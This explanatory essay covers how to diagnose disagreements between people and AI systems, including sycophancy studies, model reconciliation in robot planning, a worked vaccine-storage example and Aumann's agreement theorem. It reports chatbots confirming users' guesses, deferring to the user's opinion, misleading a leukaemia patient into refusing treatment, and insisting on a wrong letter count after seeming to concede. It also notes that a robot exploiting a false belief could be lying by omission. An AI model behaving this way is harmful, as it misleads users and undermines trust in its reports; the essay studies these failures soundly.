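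Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is false. If it picks examples to fit her guess, whatever the true rule is, then 8-10-12 was equally likely under both hypotheses and should have left her at 60%. A random example would almost certainly have refuted her guess, because only 8 of the 1,000 even sequences go up by twos.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, on average, a group of people learns nothing from such conversations. If the members mention hypotheses in proportion to how probable they find them, the expected probability of each hypothesis does not change. But each member tends to become surer of the hypothesis they mentioned.

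They tested the idea on 557 people, who played this game for three rounds with versions of GPT-5.1. Of those who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses and 5.9% of those with the ordinary chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 with the ordinary one, but fell by 57 with random numbers. Checking the confirming chatbot's examples for errors wouldn't have helped, since they were meant to obey the true rule.

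Manoranjan and colleagues describe a case with far higher stakes than this abstract game. A chatbot wrongly convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after two researchers whose study the chatbot had cited contradicted the chatbot. He eventually agreed to be treated, but it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

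Warnings may not be enough to prevent this. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people about sycophancy changed how they saw a chatbot but not how much it influenced them. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors get the model's diagnosis before giving it their own. The model then can't copy the doctor's opinion, so any agreement is better evidence.

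## Which facts would have to change for the two to agree?

When a system drops a recommendation because somebody objected, the two may agree without finding out which fact they disagreed about. Model reconciliation is a way to find that fact by calculation. It comes from automated planning, a branch of AI in which programs work out the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* because earlier planning programs explained their plans using only their own information, which doesn't help somebody whose information is different.

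### The two models

The machine's model is a list of everything its planning program works from: the starting facts, the goal, and what each available action requires, changes and costs. The person's model is the same kind of list, but it describes the situation as she sees it. If a plan has the lowest total cost in the machine's model but not in hers, she has a reason to object to it.

An explanation, in this method, is a set of changes to the person's model. Each change either adds an entry that the machine's model contains or deletes one that it doesn't. The explanation is complete if, after the changes,

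cost of the machine's plan in her model = lowest cost of any plan in her model

A minimal complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest changes.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines the person's model more narrowly, as her estimate of what the machine's model contains. A commander might know that a robot's map shows a corridor as blocked and that the map is wrong. The robot's detour wouldn't surprise her, but she would still disagree with it. If we want to use her model to find disagreements as well as surprises, it has to include her own beliefs, as it does in the example that follows.

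### A rescue robot takes the long way round

Suppose a robot has to carry a medical kit through a damaged building. The commander outside expects it to take the short corridor, which has a cost of 5, but it goes by the loading bay, which has a cost of 9. The route through the depot has a cost of 11, and the route using the lift has a cost of 12. In the commander's model, all four routes are open. The robot's model differs on three facts: there is rubble in the corridor, the depot door is locked and the lift is broken.

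The search starts with the commander's model and checks whether the robot's route is optimal in it. If it isn't, the search tries each correction on its own, then every pair, and so on, until it finds a set that makes the route optimal.

| Correction to the commander's model | Cheapest route in her model | Does the search stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Corridor, 5 | No |
| The depot door is locked | Corridor, 5 | No |
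| The lift is broken | Corridor, 5 | No |
| There is rubble in the corridor | Loading bay, 9 | Yes |

The rubble alone is therefore the minimal complete explanation. The search can find it faster by first trying corrections that affect the machine's plan or the plan the person currently prefers. The rubble affects the corridor, while the door and the lift affect neither route, so the search would try the rubble first and stop.

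The commander and the robot still disagree about the depot door and the lift. That makes no difference on this trip, but it would if the next job were to fetch something from the depot.

There may be more than one minimal explanation. If the robot's map showed flooding in the corridor as well as rubble, and the commander knew about neither, either fact alone would explain the detour. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which people valued such equivalent explanations differently. The commander might reasonably prefer whichever fact she can check.

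A later correction can also undo a minimal explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the body, so the robot's plan contains a tuck but no separate crouch. A person who thought Fetch could simply drive off will accept the plan once she learns that it has to tuck its arm first. But if she then learns that it also has to crouch, and doesn't know that tucking does both, the plan will look wrong again. To prevent this, the explanation has to include the facts that moving requires a crouch and that tucking the arm produces one.

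The search slows down as the number of differences grows. Three differences give 8 possible sets of corrections and ten give 1,024, and testing a set can mean solving a whole planning problem. On one block-stacking problem in the 2017 paper, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The share of differences that must be corrected also varies. The block-stacking problems with ten differences needed only two or three corrections, but delivery problems with five differences needed four or all five.

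The model also includes goals and penalties, so the search can treat a difference in values as a factual mistake. If the commander assigns delay a higher penalty than the robot's model does, "correcting" her figure means asking her to care less about delay.

### Testing the method on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in another paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue setting. They first put 22 people in the robot's place. Each had to justify 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on that map. Twelve participants only had to show that each route was possible and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal complete explanations. People can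 evidently produce the kind of explanation the search computes, but tend to do so only when they have to be brief.

Another 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They also lost 5 for requesting an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the routes correctly, although this doesn't show how well they would have done without explanations. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the researchers scored the answers by the robot's map, which participants couldn't check or dispute. The experiment therefore tested whether people could follow corrections without testing whether they could spot a false one.

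About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, and people aren't perfect planners. The search relies on the assumption that a person finds the best plan in her model as reliably as a program would. If she objects because of a slip in her reasoning, the search can miss the objection because no fact needs correcting.

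A robot can avoid explaining itself by following the plan the person expects, if that plan is possible. In this study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the expected plans had a cost of 16 and needed none.

Another option is to spread out a long explanation. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, broke explanations into parts and gave them while a simulated rover carried out its plan. People found this less mentally demanding than the other methods tested. But someone who hears a correction halfway through the job will have less time to object if she thinks it is false.

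### When the robot doesn't know the person's model

The search needs a copy of the person's model, which a robot rarely has. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) uses a dialogue instead. The robot proposes its plan along with any corrections. The person can accept, reply that a correction is unnecessary, name a step that wouldn't work in her model, or offer a more efficient plan. If she offers a plan, the robot checks where it fails in its own model. If the commander suggested the corridor, the robot would identify the rubble as the obstacle.

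In their example, block A sits on block B, and the task is to put B on A. The robot's plan has four steps: lift A off B, put it down, pick up B and place it on A. The person proposes only the last step, because her model doesn't require the robot to be holding B first. When the robot tells her this rule, she adds the step of picking up B. The robot then tells her that it can't pick up a block with another on top, and she accepts the four-step plan. Her model still lacks a rule about lifting one block off another, but the two can agree on this plan without it.

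Dung and Son tested the method on variations of 12 planning problems. Every dialogue ended within seven rounds, and the explanations matched those from methods that were given the person's model. But a program stood in for the person and answered truthfully and completely in the robot's terms. A real person may be unable to do that, especially if one side has no concept of the relevant fact.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the person's question as an extra constraint on the plan. "Why not the corridor?" becomes a request for the best plan that uses the corridor. The rescue robot would find no such plan, which would direct attention to the corridor without the robot having to guess what the commander believed.

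Sreedharan and colleagues consider a robot that has several candidates for a person's model. The robot can look for corrections that work for all of them, or ask the person questions to rule some out. If her answers show that she would already accept the plan, the robot can stop there, even if she would accept it partly because of a false belief. They acknowledge that exploiting what a person doesn't know in this way could count as lying by omission.

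### When the machine has the wrong fact

The main objection to model reconciliation is that it usually assumes the machine is right. Suppose a crew cleared the rubble an hour ago while the commander watched. The search would give the same result as before, and the robot would tell her that rubble was blocking the corridor. The search would have correctly identified the fact they disagree about, but it is the robot's model that needs correcting. The result is still useful if she takes it to mean that the choice of route depends on the rubble, and has somebody check the corridor.

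In the 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might negotiate a change to the robot's model instead, but their search has no step for this. They require every correction to match the robot's model so that the robot can't make its plan look good by giving an explanation that its own model contradicts. This rule prevents deliberate deception, but the robot can still give a false explanation if its model is wrong.

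Letting the person argue back isn't enough to remove the assumption. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which the person and the machine exchange arguments until she has no more questions or objections. The aim is for her to understand the machine's decision, whether or not she agrees with it. The commander could argue that a crew had cleared the corridor, but the dialogue would succeed once she understood why the robot avoided it, even if its map was still wrong.

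A two-way version must also search for the smallest change to the machine's model that would make the person's plan the best one. The two searches can differ in how many facts have to change. If the robot's map shows both rubble and flooding in the corridor, correcting the commander about either is enough to justify the detour, but her route works only if the robot is wrong about both.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a dialogue that starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't predict. A language model then works out which side is missing a fact, and the process ends when each side can predict the other's actions closely enough. This is a weak test of whether they have the facts right, since both could be wrong about the same fact and still predict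 each other perfectly.

The proposed experiment, about hosting a dinner party, also leaves out the hardest case, in which the two sides' facts contradict each other. In the experiment, each side starts with facts that are correct but incomplete, so combining the two lists gives the truth. That doesn't work if one list contains "rubble" and the other "no rubble".

To resolve it, the two sides need to weigh the evidence, such as when the robot last scanned the corridor and what the commander saw. The robot then has to give the rubble a credence instead of treating it as an accepted fact. Suppose it would have to travel 2 units into the corridor to see whether the rubble was there, and 2 units back if it was. Trying the corridor would cost 5 if it was clear and 13 if it was blocked (2 + 2 + 9). If the probability of rubble is p, the expected cost is

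5 × (1 − p) + 13 × p = 5 + 8p

This is below 9 when p is below 50%, so a robot that estimated the chance of rubble at 40% and a commander who estimated it at 5% would both favour trying the corridor, even though their estimates differed.

### Letting the person overrule the robot

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a person change the robot's facts. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why it can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model then compares the question with the robot's lists of known objects, located objects and possible actions.

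The comparison can show that the robot has no information about that kind of object, hasn't located this one, hasn't been trained in the action, or can't perform the action yet because a required condition isn't met. It can also show that there is no obstacle. If the robot reports that the microwave is closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the system overwrites the entry. If the robot has missed an object, a model that can interpret images may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the system adds the object because the user says it is there. The user can't add new kinds of object or new skills this way, because that often takes an expert.

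The system therefore assumes that the person is right about the scene. This is reasonable when she is looking at her own microwave, but less reasonable when a commander outside a damaged building has only an old map.

The researchers ran 40 test cases three times each. The system correctly explained every case of a missing object and 78.8% of the cases of a missing condition. Its suggestions for finding missing objects were right 78.1% of the time. One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers. The team hasn't yet tested whether the system helps users settle disagreements.

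### Systems without a list of facts

Model reconciliation works because a program can list the facts, change one and plan again. A language model that recommends a route has no such list. An engineer can imitate the search by adding "the corridor is clear" to the prompt and checking whether the recommendation changes, much as Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time. But she can test only the facts she thinks of, so she can't be sure she has found the smallest set. She also has to repeat each test, because the answer may vary by chance.

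Even if the recommendation changes consistently, the model may be deferring to her instead of using the fact. To check, she can add a fact that shouldn't matter, such as "the lift is working". If that changes the recommendation just as often, the disagreement probably doesn't depend on the rubble.

Besch and colleagues' tests give some idea of how much explicit lists help. When they gave the same language model a camera image and a general description of the robot, but not the robot's lists, its explanations were considerably less accurate. The model was explaining the behaviour of a robot whose data it couldn't see, so this isn't a direct test of how well a language model explains its own choices.

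Developers can keep the search possible by storing the important facts in a list, having a planning program choose the route, and using a language model only to translate between the list and the person. The language model can still make translation errors. In the robot's list, a kitchen cabinet had the product-based name "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes took to mean an Ikea bag. When Besch and colleagues added a glossary of such terms, accuracy on missing conditions rose from 78.8% to 92.4%.

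## In what order should the possible causes be tested?

A disagreement between a person and an AI system can have several causes at once, and the order in which we test them affects what the results mean. For example, a difference in their probabilities means little until we know that both probabilities are for the same claim. We therefore establish first which claim each side is assessing, then compare their information and their probabilities, and compare their goals last.

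| Test | Question for both sides | This is a cause if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Restate the claim | Can you say what you disagree about without the disputed word? | Some or all of the dispute disappears |
| 2. Match date and evidence | What date is your answer for, and what have you seen? | The answers move closer once both have the same evidence |
| 3. List accepted facts | What are you treating as settled? | One list contradicts the other, or has an entry the other side can't express |
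| 4. Ask for numbers | What probability do you give the claim? | The words differed but the numbers are close |
| 5. Separate prior from evidence | How probable was the claim before this evidence, and how strong is the evidence? | Either figure differs |
| 6. Check the inference | What follows from your own premises? | The stated conclusion doesn't follow |
| 7. Vary the costs | What would you recommend if the costs were these? | The recommendations match when the costs do |

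These tests come from separate lines of research. Evidence that one of them works doesn't show that running all seven in this order finds the right cause.

### A batch of vaccine

A weekend power cut warms the vaccine fridge at a clinic. Early on Monday, a stock-control assistant that runs on a language model reports that a batch of vaccine is spoiled and recommends throwing it away. The clinic's pharmacist says the batch isn't spoiled and wants to use it. The case and its figures are invented, and every test but one finds a cause, which would be unusual in real life.

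The first test is Chalmers's method of elimination. The two sides stop using "spoiled" and any agreed synonym, then look for a remaining disagreement that is part of the original dispute. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal, as a dispute over whether Pluto is a planet may be. A dispute over whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted of killing his ex-wife, was a murderer is not just verbal, because people who drop the word "murderer" can still disagree about whether he attacked her with a knife.

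Chalmers also suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions. The assistant uses "spoiled" for any batch that has been outside its permitted temperature range (spoiled-1). The pharmacist uses it for a batch that is too weak to protect patients (spoiled-2). They agree that the batch is spoiled-1, but the assistant still warns that it may be spoiled-2, and the pharmacist doubts it. Part of the dispute was about the word, so they now discuss only whether the batch is too weak.

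A replacement can be as vague as the original, so they may have to repeat the test, barring "weak" as well, until they reach something a laboratory could measure. The test can also fail when nothing can replace the barred word. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral term is "good". Without that word, speakers couldn't state a moral disagreement, but they might still have one. Cohnitz, another philosopher, notes that some in the field question whether drawing distinctions reliably detects or resolves verbal disputes.

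Next, the two compare dates and evidence. Since the assistant's report, the pharmacist has checked the heat-sensitive labels on the vials and found they haven't changed colour. She hasn't seen the temperature record, which shows the fridge reached 14°C. After they exchange this information, she is a little less sure of the batch, but they still disagree. She should tell the assistant only what she saw. If she writes that the labels are unchanged "so the batch is fine", the assistant may respond to her opinion instead of the labels.

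Each side then lists what it treats as settled. The assistant lists the vials as having spent nine hours in the warm fridge. The pharmacist has a colleague's signed note that they went into a working fridge after six hours, and the assistant accepts the correction. This test can also reveal a difference in representation. Suppose the pharmacist had written that vials at the back stay colder, but the assistant's records held only one temperature for the whole fridge. More readings of that single temperature would not have settled whether the back was colder.

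Nobody can list everything they take for granted. *Why They Disagree* analyzed podcast interviews about AI and found that 76% of the speakers' conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. It therefore helps to ask, for each step of an argument, what else would have to be true for it to follow. If the AI system is a planning program that stores all its facts, model reconciliation can search for the relevant ones.

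The fourth test replaces words with numbers. The assistant has called it "quite possible" that the batch is too weak, and the pharmacist has called it "unlikely". When asked for probabilities, the assistant gives 25% and the pharmacist 3%, so they disagree about the probability and not only in their choice of words.

The wording of a question can change the probability someone gives. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. Someone might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, but 4/6 when asked whether one could. So the pharmacist and the assistant must both say how probable it is that the batch *is* too weak, not whether it could be.

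To find out where the 25% and the 3% come from, we ask for the prior and the strength of the evidence separately. The pharmacist and the assistant agree on the prior, since both say that 10 batches in 100 would be too weak after six hours of this warmth. They nearly agree on the evidence. The pharmacist says an unchanged label is 4 times as probable on a sound batch as on a weak one, and the assistant says 3 times. These answers can mislead, because anyone who has already reached a conclusion can work backwards to a prior that fits it. With a language model, the pharmacist can guard against this by asking for the prior in a new conversation that doesn't mention the labels.

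The small difference over the label can't explain the large one between 3% and 25%, so the sixth test is to check the arithmetic. An unchanged label is evidence that the batch is sound, so it should lower the odds of 1 to 9 that the batch is too weak:

Pharmacist: 1/9 ÷ 4 = 1/36, a probability of 2.7%

A: 1/9 ÷ 3 = 1/27, a probability of 3.6%

The assistant would get 25% (odds of 1 to 3) if it multiplied by 3 instead of dividing. But a mismatch doesn't always mean bad reasoning, since a party may have relied on a premise it didn't mention. The pharmacist can check by starting a new conversation and giving the assistant only the premises on the list. If it answers 25% again, the inference is at fault. If it answers 3.6%, something that wasn't on the list probably influenced the first answer.

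After this correction, the two estimates are less than a percentage point apart, but the assistant still recommends discarding the batch. The remaining disagreement is about how bad each mistake would be. The clinic has instructed the assistant to treat using a weak vaccine as 50 times as bad as wasting a batch, while the pharmacist considers it 20 times as bad. The assistant therefore recommends discarding the batch if the probability that it is weak is above 1/50, or 2%, and the pharmacist would discard it above 1/20, or 5%. Both estimates lie between those thresholds, so the two would agree if they used the same ratio, discarding the batch at 50 and keeping it at 20.

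A party may give an outcome a higher probability because it would be terrible, so the pharmacist should ask for the probability again with different stakes and check that it stays the same. The 50 may also depend on a factual belief, for instance that the clinic couldn't trace the patients and vaccinate them again. The two sides would then need to put that belief through the same tests.

### Controls for a language model

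A language model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to vaccines, so the pharmacist needs some controls when she questions the assistant. She should word each question so it doesn't reveal her own view. She should also ask it in several new conversations, pasting the same evidence into each, because the line of reasoning in a single conversation may be a matter of chance.

To check for deference, she can attribute her opinion to somebody else, as in the source-attribution experiments. Suppose the assistant answers between 24% and 26% in five neutral conversations. When she adds "I think the batch is fine", the answer falls to 8%. When she instead attributes that opinion to another pharmacist who has seen the same labels and records, the answer falls only to 20%. Most of the drop therefore depends on the opinion being hers. She has to describe the other pharmacist as equally well informed,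 because otherwise the assistant could have a good reason to give her own opinion more weight.

For the diagnosis, she should use the neutral answers. Their consistency doesn't make them correct, though. All five contained the same arithmetical mistake.

### How many e's are in "seventeen"?

A failure of inference can cause a disagreement even when nothing else is in dispute. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 video in which a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three. It then spelled the word correctly, s-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n, and repeated that this made three. After Husk objected several times, it replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it said the answer was still three.

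Most of the tests take only a moment here. No word was in dispute, and the spelling doesn't depend on the date. Both sides accepted the same nine letters, neither expressed any doubt, and nothing was at stake. The remaining possible cause is the counting. Asking ChatGPT to number each e as it went, or having a program do the counting, would have made more sense than checking a dictionary, because ChatGPT already had the spelling right.

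The video doesn't show why the step failed. The model may have miscounted the letters each time, or it may have settled on "three" at the start and repeated it without using the spelling. To distinguish these explanations, someone could give the model only the nine letters in a new conversation and ask for the count. An answer of three would point to miscounting, while an answer of four would suggest that the model had been repeating its first answer.

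In the video, ChatGPT named GPT-6 as its underlying model. But an OpenAI employee told Husk that the voice mode was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so. Anyone diagnosing a disagreement with a chatbot should find out which model produced the answer, and shouldn't rely on the chatbot to identify it.

### Which fact is most worth checking?

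The tests may leave several questions open when there is time to check only one. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops, recommends looking for a crux, a proposition that would change a person's mind about the main question if they learned they were wrong about it. A double crux is a proposition that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

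In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether middle-school students should wear uniforms. One believes uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes, and the other doesn't. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about this, they can investigate that question together. In the earlier bridge example, the question of which bearings were in place was also a double crux, because answering it would have ended the dispute.

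CFAR advises people to look for their cruxes separately before comparing lists, and admits that its method for finding them is the weakest part of the technique. If someone has eight reasons for a view and any five would be enough, no single reason is a crux. According to the blog post *Training Regime Day 9*, CFAR instructors reported that they always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took five hours or more. Sabien labels the material "preliminary/tentative" in *Double Crux*, the chapter on the technique in CFAR's handbook.

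A disagreement isn't a crux if neither answer would change what either side would do. The pharmacist and the assistant differ over whether an unchanged label is 3 or 4 times as probable on a sound batch, but both figures leave the risk between 2% and 5%. The difference would matter only if the true figure were above about 5.4, which would bring the risk below the assistant's 2% threshold, or below about 2.1, which would bring it above the pharmacist's 5% threshold. It would be more useful to check whether the clinic could trace and revaccinate its patients, because the answer could change the threshold.

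It also helps if the two sides expect different answers. No one should expect evidence to raise or lower their own credence on average. So if two parties give a proposition the same probability, they should expect that learning whether it is true will, on average, leave their disagreement at least as wide as it was.

Useful cruxes can be hard to find even for people who work at it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 worked together for eight weeks in 2023. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that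 AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The gap would barely close partly because the two groups had different cruxes. The worried participants would have learned most from progress in making AI systems do what people intend, and the sceptics from lethal new technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Interviews designed to bring out cruxes can produce more informative questions than picking popular ones. *Conditional Trees* reports on 75 questions drawn from interviews with 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters. Judging by the forecasts of eight people, the questions with answers due in 2030 were on average nine times as informative about the risk of extinction as the most popular AI questions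 on two forecasting sites.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows, for the review of scientific papers, that the point on which two sides are furthest apart isn't necessarily the one to check. An AI system scores ten aspects of a paper, such as its clarity and originality, and people have time to judge only a few. If the system always rates clarity two points higher than people do, the gap is large, but asking people about clarity adds nothing because we could subtract two from the system's score. Asking people about an aspect is useful when their scores vary in ways the system's scores don't predict, and when that variation helps to predict the overall verdict.

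Tan and colleagues tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human scores on three well-chosen aspects predicted the reviewers' average verdict almost as well as scores on all ten. Choosing aspects by the size of the disagreement worked much worse. But a language model had extracted the human scores from existing reviews, so the method may do worse if reviewers answer the questions directly.

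### Attempts to classify real disagreements

Several studies have sorted real disagreements by cause, and their results bear on which tests are likely to find something. *Why They Disagree* divides the premises of an argument into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and judgments of what is desirable. Its method pairs optimistic and pessimistic arguments from guests on one podcast and looks for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. The table gives the share of root disagreements of each kind, with definitions making up the rest:

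| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | What is desirable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk from AI | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| AI and jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| AI and human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Correcting a record would therefore settle few of these disputes. In the debate about relationships, only 26% of the paired conclusions contradicted each other, which is a good reason to restate the claim first. But most of the speakers never debated each other, so they had no chance to clear up misunderstandings. Language models also classified the disagreements and supplied the unstated premises. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the classifications.

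Missing information mattered more in a study of doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors judged whether an AI model's answer to a medical question met a given standard. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of them. For a subset of the cases, other doctors had labelled the question by the kind of uncertainty in it. The doctors judging the answers disagreed in 28.0% of these cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% when medicine itself had no clear answer and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

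That supports matching the evidence early, but the labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Across all the doctors' judgments, 81.8% of the variation came from neither the doctor nor the standard. Some of it may be inconsistency, but we can't tell because no doctor judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined one kind of borderline breast biopsy repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. So it may be as necessary to ask a person the same question more than once as it is with a language model.

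Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, compared people with machines directly. They looked at 71 answers to exam questions on which one medical expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges. A senior physician sorted the likely sources of disagreement into six patterns, and some answers fitted more than one:

| Pattern | Answers | Accepted by the expert |
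| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered a different but reasonable reading of the question | 20 | 19 |
| Contained an error in unnecessary extra material | 14 | 0 |
| Used a medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | 2 |
| Was less specific than the official answer | 12 | 8 |
| Misspelled a medical term | 10 | 1 |
| Misused a real medical term | 4 | 1 |

In many of these cases, the expert and the AI judges seem to have interpreted the question differently or used different standards for calling an answer correct. The AI judges tended to look for a match with the official answer and overlook errors elsewhere. Asking both sides to explain their verdicts without the word "correct" should reveal these differences. The counts are less certain than they look, because one physician did the sorting and didn't count the same features in answers that experts and AI judges agreed on. One expert had also judged the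 control questions unusually. Without that expert's verdicts, the most common pattern falls from 20 of 71 answers to 7 of 43.

None of these three studies checked a diagnosis by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the dispute ended. A trial of the full sequence could start with a person and a system that agree, then introduce one known difference between them, such as an altered record, a new definition or a changed cost. Someone who hadn't been told the difference would then use the seven tests to look for it.

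## Should a person and a machine who know each other's opinions come to agree?

An engineer and a monitoring system may not have time to look into why they disagree, but they can still exchange probabilities. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two parties who know each other's probabilities can't go on disagreeing.

Two parties must have equal credences if they revise them by Bayes' rule, have a common prior, and have common knowledge of their present credences. A common prior means that they agreed on the probability of every possible situation before they received different information. Common knowledge means that each party knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The result holds even if neither party has any idea what evidence the other has.

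Suppose that what the engineer and the system know in common leaves 12 equally likely situations, and that a valve is open in 3 of them. The engineer's private information divides the 12 into groups and tells her which group she is in. What the two know in common includes her credence but rules out none of the groups, so her credence must be the same in every group. The valve is therefore open in the same share of situations in each group, which must be 3 in 12. The system's private information divides the situations into different groups, but the same argument applies, so both must put the probability at 25%.

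### Four announcements about a leaking pipe

Credences are rarely common knowledge at the start. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied what happens when two parties with a common prior take turns announcing their credences and revise them after each announcement. Aaronson notes in *The Complexity of Agreement* that if the number of possible situations is finite, the two must eventually reach the same credence.

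The economists' example has nine equally likely states, which we can picture as nine sections of a pipe with a leak in one of them. A road crosses sections 3 and 4, and the question is whether the leak is under the road. The engineer's instruments show whether the leak is in sections 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The system's sensors show whether it is in sections 1–4, sections 5–8 or section 9. Each party knows how the other's equipment divides the pipe, but not what it shows today. The leak is in section 1.

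| Speaker | Sections the speaker considers possible | Announced probability | What the listener learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | The leak isn't in 7–9, or she would have said 0 |
| System | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | The leak is in 1–4, or the system would have said 0 |
| Engineer | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | The leak isn't in 4, or she would have said 1 |
| System | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing new |

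The engineer's second 1/3 is new evidence, unlike most repeated claims, because she gives it after hearing the system's answer of 1/2. If the leak were in section 4, her instruments would have shown 4–6, and she would have inferred from the system's answer that the leak was in 4 and therefore certainly under the road. Her second 1/3 rules this out, so the system drops section 4 and lowers its probability to 1/3.

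The two agree on 1/3 although the leak isn't under the road, so agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. They can also agree without having shared what they know. Suppose a pump runs only when two switches are in the same position. The engineer can see one switch, the system monitors the other, and every combination of positions is equally likely. Both will put the probability that the pump is running at 50%, and they will learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, however many times they do it. If they told each other the switch positions instead, both would know whether the pump is running.

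A conversation between ideal reasoners would sound odd. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice says 90%. Aaronson argues that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a small move to 10% or 15% out of respect for her opinion. That is correct for an observer who knows only what Alice has announced, but not always for Alice. In the leak example, someone who heard the engineer's first answer of 1/3 would know only that the leak was in sections 1–6. The system would answer 1/2 if the leak was in four of those sections and 0 if it was in the other two, so this listener should expect 1/3 on average. But the engineer knows that the leak is in sections 1–3, so she can predict that the system will answer 1/2.

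### When the priors differ

Suppose section 3 is old pipe, and the engineer thinks it is four times as likely to leak as any other section. The system still treats all nine sections as equally likely, and each party knows how the other weights them. Her instruments place the leak in sections 1–3, so she gives a leak under the road a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. Only that reading would have led her to 2/3, so the system infers that the leak is in sections 1–3 and gives the same event a probability of 1/3. The two now have the same information and know each other's probabilities, but they will stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however long they talk.

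Aumann's argument fails here because the two no longer agree on how probable the claim is given what they know in common. The announcements also become harder to interpret. If the system had wrongly assumed that the engineer used equal weights, it could not have interpreted her first answer of 2/3, because equal weights would have led her to answer either 1/3 or 0.

Aaronson points out that two people with a common prior would assign the same probabilities to every reading of an ambiguous sentence and to every way of weighing evidence. Many everyday explanations of why people disagree therefore explain why they lack a common prior.

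Some theorists doubt that a difference in priors can be reasonable. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, the difference comes from experience, and we can go back to the priors they had before those teachers. Aaronson describes how the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson take this argument back to conception, where only genes are left to explain the difference. It is then hard to see why anyone should favour a prior they wouldn't have had with other genes.

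This regress doesn't work for an engineer and a machine, because they have no shared starting point to go back to. But the question about favouring one's own prior still applies, so the engineer needs a better reason for her factor of four than that it is hers. She could look for one in the maintenance records. If old sections have leaked four times as often as new ones, the system should adopt her weights.

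### How long would agreement take?

Aaronson proved that two parties with a common prior can bring their opinions within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. This number doesn't depend on how much either party knows, and the result holds even if each message is only two bits long, which allows just four different signals. He had at first suspected that honest, rational people go on disagreeing because reaching agreement would take an impossibly long conversation.

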